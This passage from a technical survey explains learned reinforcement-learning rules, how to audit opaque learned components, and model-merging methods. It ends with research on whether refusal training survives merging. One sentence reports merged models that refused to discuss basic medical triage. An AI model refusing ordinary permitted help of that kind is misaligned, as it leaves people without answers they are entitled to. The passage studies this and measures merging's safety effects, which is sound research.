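Lu and colleagues replace $f$ with a small network that has one hidden layer of 128 units and 1,152 weights in total. Four of its eight inputs are $1-r$, $(1-r)^2$, $\log r$ and $(\log r)^2$, and the other four are the same quantities multiplied by $A$.

The design ensures that the network meets the conditions whatever its weights are. All eight inputs are zero at $r = 1$, and the network has no bias terms, so its output there is also zero. A final step subtracts a millionth and replaces negative results with zero, so the output is never negative and is flat in a tiny region around $r = 1$.

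The team added PPO's penalty to the network's output before that last step, so the search began close to PPO. If PPO had been optimal, the network could have learned to add nothing. An evolutionary search then ran for 672 generations of 32 candidates on a single task, in which a simulated robot called Ant learns to walk. The search took two days on four GPUs. The team calls the resulting rule Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO).

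Starting from PPO helped a great deal. In another experiment, the team meta-trained a drift network from scratch on 350 TPU chips for two days. The network learned to clip much as PPO does, though only for negative advantages, and it performed far worse than LPO.

### From a heat map to a formula

LPO's penalty depends on only two numbers, $r$ and $A$, so Lu and colleagues could show all of it in a heat map with one number on each axis. The colour gives the slope of the agent's score in $r$, which is how strongly the rule pushes the action's probability up or down. The researchers named the two main features they found.

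With **rollback**, LPO lowers the probability of a bad action but raises it again if it falls too far, whereas PPO only stops lowering it. With **cautious optimism**, LPO keeps raising the probability of a good action beyond PPO's limit, but with weaker and weaker updates, and it ignores the most extreme advantages, which may come from errors in the value estimates. Both features keep the agent trying a range of actions. In the Ant task, the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions, stayed well above PPO's.

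The team then wrote a formula with both features, which they call Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - \alpha\tanh((r-1)A/\alpha)\big) & \text{if } A \ge 0\\[2pt] \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\log(r)\,A - \beta\tanh(\log(r)\,A/\beta)\big) & \text{if } A < 0\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. (In work on language models, DPO nearly always means Direct Preference Optimization, an unrelated method that trains a model on people's choices between two answers.)

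For $A = 1$ and $r = 1.5$, the penalty is 0.5 − 2 tanh(0.25), or about 0.01, where PPO charges 0.3. The slope of $rA - f$ then gives the push. Here it is for several cases, with ε = 0.2 for PPO:

| Advantage | Ratio r | Push under PPO | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

An advantage of 8 produces a weaker push than an advantage of 1, which shows the caution about extreme values. In the last two rows, the push changes sign at a ratio of about 0.56 for an advantage of −1 and about 0.76 for an advantage of −3. The limit applies to each update separately, so a bad action can still become rare over many updates.

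A reader can also check the conditions by hand. The first holds because ReLU never outputs a negative number. At $r = 1$, both $r-1$ and $\log r$ are zero, so the penalty is zero too. Near that point, $\tanh x$ is almost equal to $x$, so the two terms nearly cancel and the slope at $r = 1$ is zero.

The formula therefore has its guarantee even if it is a poor copy of the network. A formula distilled from a learned optimizer has no comparable guarantee and is only as trustworthy as its fit. Lu and colleagues chose their formula by looking at the plot, not by fitting it automatically, and they left out LPO's sharp spikes near $r = 1$ in two corners of the map. Adding the spikes to the formula did not improve its results, so the team suspects that they are accidents of the network's design.

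DPO matched LPO and beat PPO on most of the Brax simulator's robot tasks, with ten runs per task. All three used settings that people had chosen for PPO, which if anything favours PPO. The team also ran all three on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games quite unlike the walking robot, again with settings tuned for PPO. They admit that the search may have adapted to details of the Brax version of PPO, which favours speed over efficient use of experience. An auditor should repeat the comparison in a different code base.

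### Learned Policy Gradient

LPO assumes a value function. Two years earlier, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had asked whether a search could find a substitute for it. Their agents produce a policy and a vector of 30 numbers for every state, and nobody specifies what the vector should predict. The rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network that reads a stretch of experience from the last step to the first. For each step, it outputs a target for the vector and an adjustment to the probability of the action taken.

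A useful vector affects the policy only indirectly, over many updates, so meta-training was unstable until the team added several stabilising terms. They meta-trained LPG on 15 kinds of toy problem, mostly small grids where an agent collects objects. LPG beat the hand-made rule A2C on most of these. Agents trained with LPG also outperformed humans on 14 Atari games, though LPG did worse than A2C on Atari overall.

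To find out what the vectors contained, the team held a policy fixed and let LPG update only the vectors. They then trained a small separate network to compute the true values from the vectors and tested it on new grids. It was almost as accurate as a standard method for learning values, and it could also recover values for shorter time horizons, which a single value per state can't provide. Since the network worked on new grids, LPG seems to make its agents' vectors encode values in the same way.

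This shows that the vectors contain values, but it doesn't show that LPG uses those values as a person would. LPG does seem to need the vectors, since a version that had to use an ordinary value function performed much worse. When the team checked for instability, vectors that started from different random numbers ended up almost the same, but LPG, unlike classical methods, has no proof that this always happens.

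### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, a system published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), scaled this idea up. Its agents also make predictions with no preset meaning, both for states and for individual actions. The researchers fixed the meaning of some other outputs, including an ordinary estimate of action values. A network takes the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes as input, and sets targets for the policy and the predictions. The team meta-trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on 103 environments.

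The results are much stronger than LPG's. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of scores) of 13.86 for Disco57 on Atari, ahead of all earlier published rules. Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels that were not used in its meta-training, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103 did about as well on Atari and better on all the other benchmarks, reaching human level in the survival game Crafter. Disco103's meta-training took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours.

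Kemaev and colleagues also report that the predictions identify upcoming events, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's future entropy. In their analysis, the predictions often spike shortly before a large reward, and they draw on different parts of the screen from the policy and the value estimate. When the team altered predictions for later steps, the targets for the current step changed substantially.

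The last result is the most informative because it comes from an intervention, while the other findings are correlations. It shows that the rule builds its targets partly from its agents' own later predictions, much as a value function is usually learned. Predicting the policy's entropy in advance could help a rule treat confident and hesitant stretches of play differently, but that is a guess. According to the notes, there is no clear account of what each learned signal represents.

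### What an outsider can audit

The team released the weights of Disco103 and the code for meta-training and evaluation under an open licence, so an outsider can run the rule on any task, change its inputs, record its internal state and interfere with it. Asystemoffields counts 754,778 parameters in *disco-103*, a port of the rule to PyTorch. The human-made parts of the rule, such as the form of the loss, are readable, but the network itself is opaque, and there is no theorem for it like the one for LPO.

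According to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), the original team's published analysis examined the predictions of Disco57, but the public weights belong to Disco103. The findings may not carry over, so an auditor should repeat the tests on the released rule.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) froze Disco103 and used it to train small agents on six standard tasks. Disco103 trailed DQN, a hand-made rule from 2015, on four of them. On the Atari game Breakout, agents scored 1.55 with Disco103, 9.18 with DQN and 1.42 with a rule that had no meta-training. On Qbert, Disco103 was well ahead, with 874 against 409. The test shows that users can't count on the published scores in a different setting. It doesn't refute those scores, because these agents trained for only 4 million steps and saw the game's memory contents instead of images.

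Disco103 has an internal state, or memory, that it carries between updates throughout an agent's training. Luo calls his study the first causal audit of such a state. In the main experiment, agents played Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, while Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant. With its memory intact, the rule worked for multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When he reset the memory to zero after every update, it worked only from 1 to 1,000. So the memory helps the rule cope with small rewards, at least in Catch. In a simplified Breakout, resetting the memory did not narrow the range.

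Luo also gave an agent with tiny rewards the memory from a run with huge ones. When the rule could keep updating this memory, the agent scored 0.53, where 1 is perfect play. When Luo instead restored the huge-reward memory after every update, the agent scored 0.02. With a memory from a run with equally tiny rewards, the agent scored about 0.9 in both cases.

These experiments let a user make some predictions, for example that reusing a saved memory on a task with different rewards is risky, but they don't explain how the network computes its targets. The tasks were also tiny. Learning failed in all 30 runs on the full Atari game Pong, so Luo could not test the memory there.

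One of his checks is useful for any behavioural audit. After he reversed the controls in Catch, Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN, but DQN was still learning from a far larger store of old experience. When the stores were the same size, DQN did slightly better.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. The paper reports that the predictions drifted towards maximum entropy, where they would convey almost nothing. If so, the account in terms of upcoming rewards may fail as soon as a second learner joins. The paper also reports that the drifting predictions still helped, by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a few actions. The entropy figure needs checking, because the paper gives 8.485 nats for predictions with 600 bins, and a single distribution over 600 bins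 can't exceed ln 600, or about 6.4 nats. The figure must combine several distributions or contain an error.

### Why one rule became a formula

LPO's penalty depends on two numbers, so a grid with ten values for each needs 100 points and fits on a page. LPG takes in 64 numbers for each time step, so the same grid would need 10⁶⁴ points for a single step. DiscoRL's Disco103 has even more inputs. For either of these rules, an analyst has to choose a few slices to look at and may miss the important ones.

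LPO also has no memory, so the same $r$ and $A$ give the same penalty throughout training, and one plot stays valid. Disco103 can make different updates from identical experience depending on what happened earlier, as the transplants show.

The theory also helped, because it had already settled what the rest of the rule should look like. That left only one small function to explain, and it gave Lu and colleagues a way to test their formula without the network. They deliberately used few inputs, partly because more would have made the result harder to analyse. The drawback is that LPO could never have discovered a new kind of prediction. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers have made few direct comparisons between ways of learning such rules.

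An auditor may be able to remove one of these obstacles from Disco103 by freezing its memory. On a larger version of Catch, Luo froze the memory after 400 updates and let training continue. The agents still scored 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the normal rule and 0.79 with the memory held at zero. With the memory frozen, the network's response to a given stretch of experience no longer depends on earlier updates, but an auditor would also have to freeze the running averages that the rule keeps. The rule would then be a fixed function that gives the same output each time an auditor tests it on the same input, though it would still have far too many inputs to plot.

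## Auditing a merged model

A merged language model has far more inputs than Disco103, so nobody can plot everything it does either. But a short recipe specifies exactly how its weights were computed from the source models, and anyone who has the recipe and those models can repeat the merge without any training. The resulting billions of weights are as opaque as those of the sources. An auditor can therefore check the recipe almost completely, but has to treat the model as new and untested.

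### Task vectors

A merge multiplies each source's task vector, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$, by a coefficient $\lambda_i$ and adds the results to the base model. With one source and a coefficient of 1, the merge is the source model. A negative coefficient moves the model away from what the source learned. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector of the same size left it at 4.8%. The direction of a task vector therefore carries information about the task, although nobody can read that information from the numbers.

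Adding task vectors also works well in many cases. For eight image tasks, models merged from two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were mostly close to orthogonal (at right angles), which probably limits how much they interfere with each other. But two sources can still change the same weight in opposite directions.

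### TIES and DARE on three weights

Suppose a base model has the weights 0.020, −0.010 and 0.015. A mathematics model and a medical model, both fine-tuned from it, change them as follows, in thousandths:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Medical model | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Plain average | +0.9 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| TIES | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |

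The plain average nearly cancels the changes to the third weight, so neither model's change survives. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, avoid this in three steps:

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero. The default keeps the top 20%, but here it is two out of three, so both models lose their change to weight 2.
2. **Choose a sign.** Add up the remaining changes to each weight and take the sign of the sum. For weight 3, −0.6 + 0.9 is +0.3, so the sign is positive.
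3. **Average the agreeing values.** Weight 1 gets (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. For weight 3, only the medical model's +0.9 agrees with the chosen sign.

TIES then multiplies the result by a scaling factor, 1 by default, and adds it to the base. The merged weights are 0.0209, −0.0100 and 0.0159. The merged model raises the third weight, which the mathematics model had lowered. This can still be a good compromise over millions of weights. In the team's tests, TIES beat the strongest other merging method by an average of 2.3 percentage points on language tasks and 1.7 on vision tasks. With the language model T5-base, however, the TIES merge averaged 73.9%, below the 82.8% average of the separate specialists.

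DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drops each change at random with probability $p$ and multiplies the surviving ones by $1/(1-p)$. With $p$ = 0.5, this amounts to one coin toss per change. Suppose the tosses remove the mathematics model's changes to weights 2 and 3 and the medical model's change to weight 1. The mathematics model is left with +2.0, 0 and 0, and the medical model with 0, −0.6 and +1.8. Their average is +1.0, −0.3 and +0.9. Other tosses would give other weights, but over all possible tosses every change δ keeps its average value:

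$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = \delta$$

An average helps little with three weights, but a unit in a large network adds up thousands of contributions, so the random errors partly cancel. For $n$ equal contributions and a drop rate of $p$, the typical relative error of the sum is $\sqrt{p/((1-p)\,n)}$. If DARE drops 90% of 4,096 contributions, the error is about 5%. Real contributions differ in size and sign, so the true error is larger, but the formula fits the finding that larger models tolerate higher drop rates. DARE could often remove 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on performance.

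DARE drops weight changes at random before merging. Fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002, but further pre-training on a large body of text can bring the changes to around 0.03, which is too large for DARE to work. A common combination, DARE-TIES, applies the sign rule of TIES after the random dropping.

### Evolving a recipe for Japanese mathematics

Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI wanted a model that could solve mathematical problems in Japanese (*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024). They merged Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, with two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. All three were fine-tuned from Mistral-7B.

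The test had 250 Japanese word problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The search used 1,069 other problems, which the team translated from the test set of GSM8K, an English benchmark. The benchmark's training set was unsuitable because the mathematics models had already trained on it.

**Searching in parameter space.** This search used DARE-TIES and evolved a coefficient and a density (the share of changes that DARE keeps) for each source, six numbers in total. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws sets of numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the sets that scored best. The team ran 1,000 trials. Using separate settings for different groups of layers did not notably improve the results, which the team attributes to the small amount of data.

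**Searching in data-flow space.** The other search leaves all weights unchanged and chooses which layer of which model processes the text next. Two models with 32 layers each, plus the option of doing nothing, give 65 choices per step, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸ paths of 60 steps. To reduce this number, the method puts all 64 layers in order, places three copies of that sequence end to end, and searches only over which of the 192 positions to switch on or off, which leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁷ paths. Because a layer may now receive input from a layer it never worked with in training, the search also evolves a scaling factor $W_{ij}$, which multiplies the input that layer $j$ receives from layer $i$.

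The two searches can follow each other, with the result of the first as a source for the second.

| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES without a search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Evolved coefficients and densities | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Evolved layer path (Abel and Shisa Gamma) | 36.4 | 53.2 |
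| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

Fine-tuning the sources on the same 1,069 problems reached at most 43.2% in mathematics, and that model's general Japanese score fell to 55.9. The parameter search was therefore clearly worthwhile, but the case for adding the path search is weaker. Adding it raised the mathematics score from 52.0% to 55.2%, a gain of eight problems out of 250, and each score has a standard error of about three percentage points. With larger source models, of 13 billion weights, the gain was again small, from 31.2% to 34.0%.

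A source model's low score can reflect language rather than mathematical ability. WizardMath solves 83.2% of the GSM8K problems in English. When the team compared one merged model with its mathematics source, they found problems that the source had solved correctly, but in English. Part of the merged model's gain therefore comes from a change of language, which is useful but less surprising than new mathematical ability.

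### What the evolved numbers revealed

The three coefficients were similar and summed to about 2, so the best merge amplified what the sources had learned instead of averaging it. The densities differed more, and the Japanese model had the highest. Akiba and colleagues suspect that this model was hard to thin out because its base had been further pre-trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. This explanation agrees with the known weakness of DARE.

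The evolved path began with almost every layer of the first model and then alternated between the two. Setting all scaling factors to 1 lowered performance by more than 20 percent. In the 13-billion-weight experiments, the path search reached 23.2% with the mathematics model first and 12.8% with the Japanese model first. The paper's text contradicts its table on which order scored higher, so an auditor should work from the configuration file rather than a description.

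One path found by the search skipped layer 30 of the mathematics model MetaMath. The team then deleted that layer from the original MetaMath, and its score rose from 8% to 10%. They conclude that the search can find layers that hurt performance on a task. The gain is only five more problems solved, but the method is sound because it turns an odd detail of the recipe into a prediction that can be tested by deleting one layer.

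A source's presence in a recipe doesn't prove that it helps. Adding eight models with no connection to Japanese or mathematics, such as a German one and a biomedical one, lowered the score from 50.0% to 40.8%. The search removed only some of their influence.

### Evolving boundaries and populations

Later searches produce longer recipes. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) also evolves the boundaries between merged parts. Its system, M2N2, keeps an archive of models. It picks two, draws a mixing ratio and a split point, and mixes the weights before the split in that ratio and those after it in the reverse ratio. The child enters the archive if it beats the worst member. Models that solve the same training question share the credit for it, which rewards a model for solving what others can't. M2N2 also tends to pick a second parent that is strong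 where the first is weak.

M2N2 and CMA-ES each merged a mathematics specialist, which scored 74.22% on GSM8K and zero on a web-shopping test, with a shopping specialist, which scored 6.29% and 88.88. M2N2's merged model scored 40.16% on GSM8K and 86.81 on the shopping test, while CMA-ES, using one coefficient per layer, produced a model that scored 47.19% and 50.93. M2N2's model had the higher average, 63.49, but lost almost half of the mathematics specialist's GSM8K score. Removing M2N2's movable split points lowered the average to 61.15. Removing its rule for choosing partners lowered it only to 63.04, which is within the spread of the three runs.

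M2N2's recipe for a merged model is a family tree with a mixing ratio and a split point for each merge. The language-model runs used no random mutations, and each merge only combines its parents' weights, so every segment of the final model is still a weighted sum of the two original models. An auditor may therefore be able to replace the tree with a simpler list of segment boundaries and coefficients.

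*Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) also evolves a population of specialists, and it reports new abilities. Of the questions that every initial model had failed, the final model solved 13.95% on the science test ARC-C, 9.46% on MMLU and 2.26% on the mathematics test MATH. ARC-C and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, mostly with four options, so random guessing would solve about 25% of such questions, and the results on these two tests are no evidence of new ability. The MATH result is harder to get by guessing, but it needs a control, such as the share that an original model solves on a second attempt with reworded questions.

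*Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) adds pruning to the search and selects for models with many zero weights as well as good scores. This is meant to let skills combine as separate modules. If that works, an auditor would have fewer weights to trace, though a sparse network can still be hard to interpret.

Searches also now need less computation. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), presents MERGE³, which cuts the computation needed for evaluation by up to 50 times. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a candidate's ability from a few well-chosen questions. An auditor should rescore the winner on the full test, because the search used only estimates and, like any search, may have favoured a model whose score was overestimated.

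### What theory predicts

A merge can fail completely even when both sources are good. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this because each unit keeps its role. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared starting point the most important condition for merging, and give a bound on the damage from averaging two models:

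$$f\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{f(\theta_1)+f(\theta_2)}{2} \le \frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the loss and $L$ limits how quickly its slope can change. If the task vectors are orthogonal, the squared distance is the sum of their squared lengths. Changes 15 times as large, such as 0.03 instead of 0.002, make the bound 225 times as loose, which is why heavily retrained models are risky to merge. But nobody knows a useful value of $L$ for a large language model, and a loose bound doesn't mean that a merge will fail.

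Crisostomi explains why addition works at all. After one step of gradient descent on a task's full data, the task vector is the negative gradient times the learning rate η. For two tasks A and B,

$$\tau_A + \tau_B = -\eta\,\nabla\big(f_A + f_B\big)(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

which is exactly one step of training on both tasks together. Later steps start from different weights, so the equality becomes an approximation. One consequence is that a better specialist isn't always a better ingredient, since longer training may improve the specialist while weakening the approximation.

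The thesis also shows that a few directions account for most of a task vector in each layer, and uses them to reduce interference between tasks. These findings do not yet let an auditor predict a merge's behaviour from its recipe. Abrantes and colleagues note that there is still no standard measure of whether two models are compatible.

### The four steps of an audit

An auditor can recompute the model by downloading the sources, following the recipe and comparing the result with the published file, weight by weight. A match shows that the developer used these sources and settings and did no further training. The recipe must specify the exact version of every source, the software, the number format and, for DARE, the random seed. The number format matters because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012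 apart, so rounding at a different stage can alter many weights.

If the developer has lost the coefficients of a plain sum of task vectors, the auditor can recover them. For nearly orthogonal vectors,

$$\lambda_i \approx \frac{(\theta_{\text{merged}}-\theta_{\text{base}})\cdot\tau_i}{\lVert\tau_i\rVert^2}$$

and an ordinary least-squares fit handles the other cases. Whatever remains after subtracting the fitted vectors came from somewhere else, such as an unlisted source or later fine-tuning. A lost DARE seed is a bigger problem. With two sources and plain addition, each weight's change must still equal one of four values: nothing, the first source's rescaled change, the second's, or both together. The auditor can check this, but not whether the developer really left the choice to chance.

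The auditor removes one source at a time, keeping all other settings fixed, and measures what the merge loses. This shows what a source contributes alongside the others, which can differ from what it contributes alone. If two sources both supply good Japanese, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both ruins the model. Three sources give only eight combinations, including the bare base model, so the auditor should test them all, but eleven sources give 2,048.

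Under sign rules, removing one source can strengthen another, which complicates the comparison. In the example with three weights, removing the medical model changes the third weight from +0.9 to −0.6, because the mathematics model's change is no longer outvoted. Parts of a single model also interact. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes moving blocks of weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Refusals depended mostly on the MLP layers, which process each word separately, but moving a selected subset of these blocks worked better than moving all of them.

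An auditor can test which evolved numbers matter by replacing them with a common value, one group at a time. If the score hardly changes, the differences within that group don't matter, and the recipe can be shortened. For the Japanese mathematics model, the auditor could first give all three sources the same coefficient and keep their evolved densities, then give them the same density and keep their evolved coefficients. The evolved coefficients are already nearly equal, which suggests that only the second change would lower the score. The gap between 35.2% and 52.0% shows that the settings matter as a whole, but not which ones matter.

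**The merged model needs new tests.** The first three steps cover where the weights came from and which settings raise a score, but only new tests show how the model behaves. These tests have to include abilities the search never measured. The evolved Japanese model had a higher general average than Shisa Gamma, but it scored 65.7 on JNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with Shisa Gamma's 72.1. After the path search, it scored 50.3.

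| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute from the recipe | The file matches its stated origin | Whether the sources are sound |
| Remove sources | Which sources the score depends on | How a source produces its effect |
| Flatten coefficients | Which settings matter | Why the important ones have these values |
| Test behaviour | Performance on the tested cases | Behaviour on other cases |

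### Whether safety training survives

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but a search that scores merges only on mathematics does not reward preserving this behavior. Akiba and colleagues say their study does not cover alignment, meaning training a model to behave as people intend. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that, with several popular methods, a merge can also inherit a fault from a single source model.

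The evidence on refusals is mixed. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Gemma-3-1B, one to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and the other to refuse harmful prompts. They then merged the two, weighting them equally.

| Model | Correct harm ratings | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
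|---|---|---|---|
| Rating specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Merging preserved refusal but not judgment. A fourth method, SLERP, gave almost the same results as the linear average. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so opposing directions can't explain the loss of judgment. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer, and its sign prevailed in 73.5% of the sign conflicts in individual weights.

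Training set size is probably not the whole explanation. The refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as much data, so the team repeated the experiment with equal amounts. Linear averaging, SLERP and TIES still got at most 10.5% of the ratings right. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusals fell to 29.2%. A linear average halves both task vectors, and half of the rating vector may be too weak to work even alone. Averaging the rating specialist with the unchanged base model would test this.

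Choudhary and colleagues identified which attention heads (units that carry information between words) each model needed. Every merge still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the rating specialist had needed, yet none could rate prompts reliably. According to the researchers, summary statistics of the weights do not reveal this damage. The study covers one small model and one pair of skills, but it gives a strong reason to test a merged model's behaviour directly.

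Merging a safety-trained model with its own base version can also make it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell towards the base model's level as more of that model was mixed in. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Its measurements on two models fit this claim but don't prove it in general, because behaviour need not change steadily between two sets of weights.

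Merging can also restore a model's safety. Models trained to specialize in medicine or finance often lose some of it. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) shows that adding the task vector of a safety-trained model recovers much of what was lost, with little or no loss of expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports a similar benefit from merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, without new safety data.

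A single refusal rate is a poor safety test for a merged model. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes simple merges that refused to discuss basic medical triage, and others that had drifted away from the safety-trained source but whose answers still passed a toxicity filter. The auditor should separately measure refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones and graded judgments of risk, and compare the merged model with every source model on each.

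## Choosing between a readable and an opaque search space

The people who set up a search fix the form of its result before it starts, and often part of its content. A search over merge coefficients, for example, can only return weights that nobody can read, so an auditor has to rely mostly on tests. In Lion's search, Chen and colleagues gave each program two extra variables for storing information between steps, so no optimizer they found could need more memory than AdamW. They also tried loops and conditional statements, saw no improvement and left them out. Earlier searches built short formulas from fixed ingredients such as momentum and could not change how momentum itself worked, so they could not have found Lion.

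Anyone who commissions a search can therefore ask for readable results, but needs to know what they would give up to get them. Google chose code over a neural network for its scheduling rule but did not publish the comparison. A later study compares several options directly.

### Five ways to find the same component

In July 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared five approaches to finding components for reinforcement learning:

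- Black-box learning meta-trains a neural network.
- Same-size distillation trains a second network of the same design to copy the first one's outputs on artificial inputs.
- Smaller distillation does the same with layers half as wide.
- Symbolic distillation evolves a formula that copies those outputs.
- Language-model proposal starts from a hand-made rule. OpenAI's o3-mini writes a new version in code, the team trains agents with it, and the model receives the score before it makes its next suggestion.

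The team left out direct evolution of programs. The search that found Lion used this approach and had to score up to 30,000 programs in one run. In reinforcement learning, each score requires agents to play through a simulator. A GPU can run many copies of one network in parallel with different weights, but this is much harder with programs because each has its own sequence of operations. A language model needs to propose only tens of candidates.

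The team tested the approaches on Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and two learned optimizers. The simpler optimizer, called No Features, receives a weight, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. The other, OPEN, also receives random noise, the progress of training, the weight's depth in the network and the activity of the neuron it feeds. The team tested OPEN with and without its own memory.

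Most meta-training used either the walking robot Ant or four of the simplified MinAtar games. The team then trained agents in ten environments, including other robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game. LPG was trained on small grids and then transferred to MinAtar. For OPEN with memory, the team used an optimizer it had already published.

| Component | Inputs | Own memory | On the meta-training tasks | On other tasks |
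|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7, computed from 2 numbers | No | Proposals worst, the rest similar | Proposals best |
| No Features | 8 | No | Proposals best | Proposals best |
| OPEN without memory | 20, including noise | No | Formulas and proposals failed | Formulas and proposals failed |
| LPG | 19 | Yes | Not compared | Distilled networks somewhat better than the original |
| OPEN with memory | 20, including noise | Yes | Original network strong | Proposals best |

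Readability therefore reduced performance little or not at all with a few simple inputs, but it removed nearly all the performance for OPEN without memory. Distilling one network into another of the same size sometimes improved results on new tasks, perhaps because copying reduces overfitting to the meta-training tasks. The copy is still opaque, and copying can't fix a bad original. The No Features network failed to learn on Ant, and so did its copies.

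### Why formulas failed with many inputs

For LPO's penalty, which depends only on the ratio $r$ and the advantage $A$, the distilled formulas performed about as well as the network. But reading them shows that the printed formula from Ant meets all three conditions of LPO's guarantee (never negative, and both zero and flat at $r = 1$), while the one from MinAtar does not. For an advantage of 1, the MinAtar formula is approximately $0.57(r-1)$ near $r = 1$, so it has a slope there and is negative just below 1. The team had made the search use $r-1$ and $\log r$ to favour valid formulas, but it could still produce an invalid one.

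With eight inputs, the No Features formula from MinAtar produced invalid numbers on other tasks. With 20, the search found almost nothing. After combining its constants, the OPEN formula from Ant is

$$\Delta = -0.00041 - 0.00014\,\tanh\!\big(e^{|\ell|}\big)\,\xi$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the size of one running average and $\xi$ is random noise. Since $e^{|\ell|}$ is at least 1, the hyperbolic tangent stays between 0.76 and 1. The formula never uses the direction of the gradient, so it gives every weight about the same shift plus noise, and no agent can learn from that. A reader can see this without training anything.

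Goldie and colleagues kept the formula with the smallest squared error. When a regression finds no pattern, it does best by predicting a constant near the average output, which is probably why formulas like this one were chosen. Patterns also become much harder to find as inputs are added. A formula with ten places for a variable can be filled in about 1,000 ways with two variables, a billion with eight and 6 × 10¹² with 19.

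A component with memory is harder still to express as a formula, because its output also depends on earlier inputs. Zheng and colleagues handled a learned optimizer with one input by giving the regression that input's last 20 values. For LPG's 19 inputs, the same window makes 19 × 20 = 380 variables, and about 6 × 10²⁵ ways to fill ten places in a formula. Goldie and colleagues judged this infeasible and did not try it, so their prediction that formulas fail for components with memory is untested. A window of 20 steps might also be too short, since OPEN's memory can run through tens of thousands of steps, and even neural networks trained on sequences of 20 or 100 steps copied it poorly.

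### Why the proposals stayed close to their starting rule

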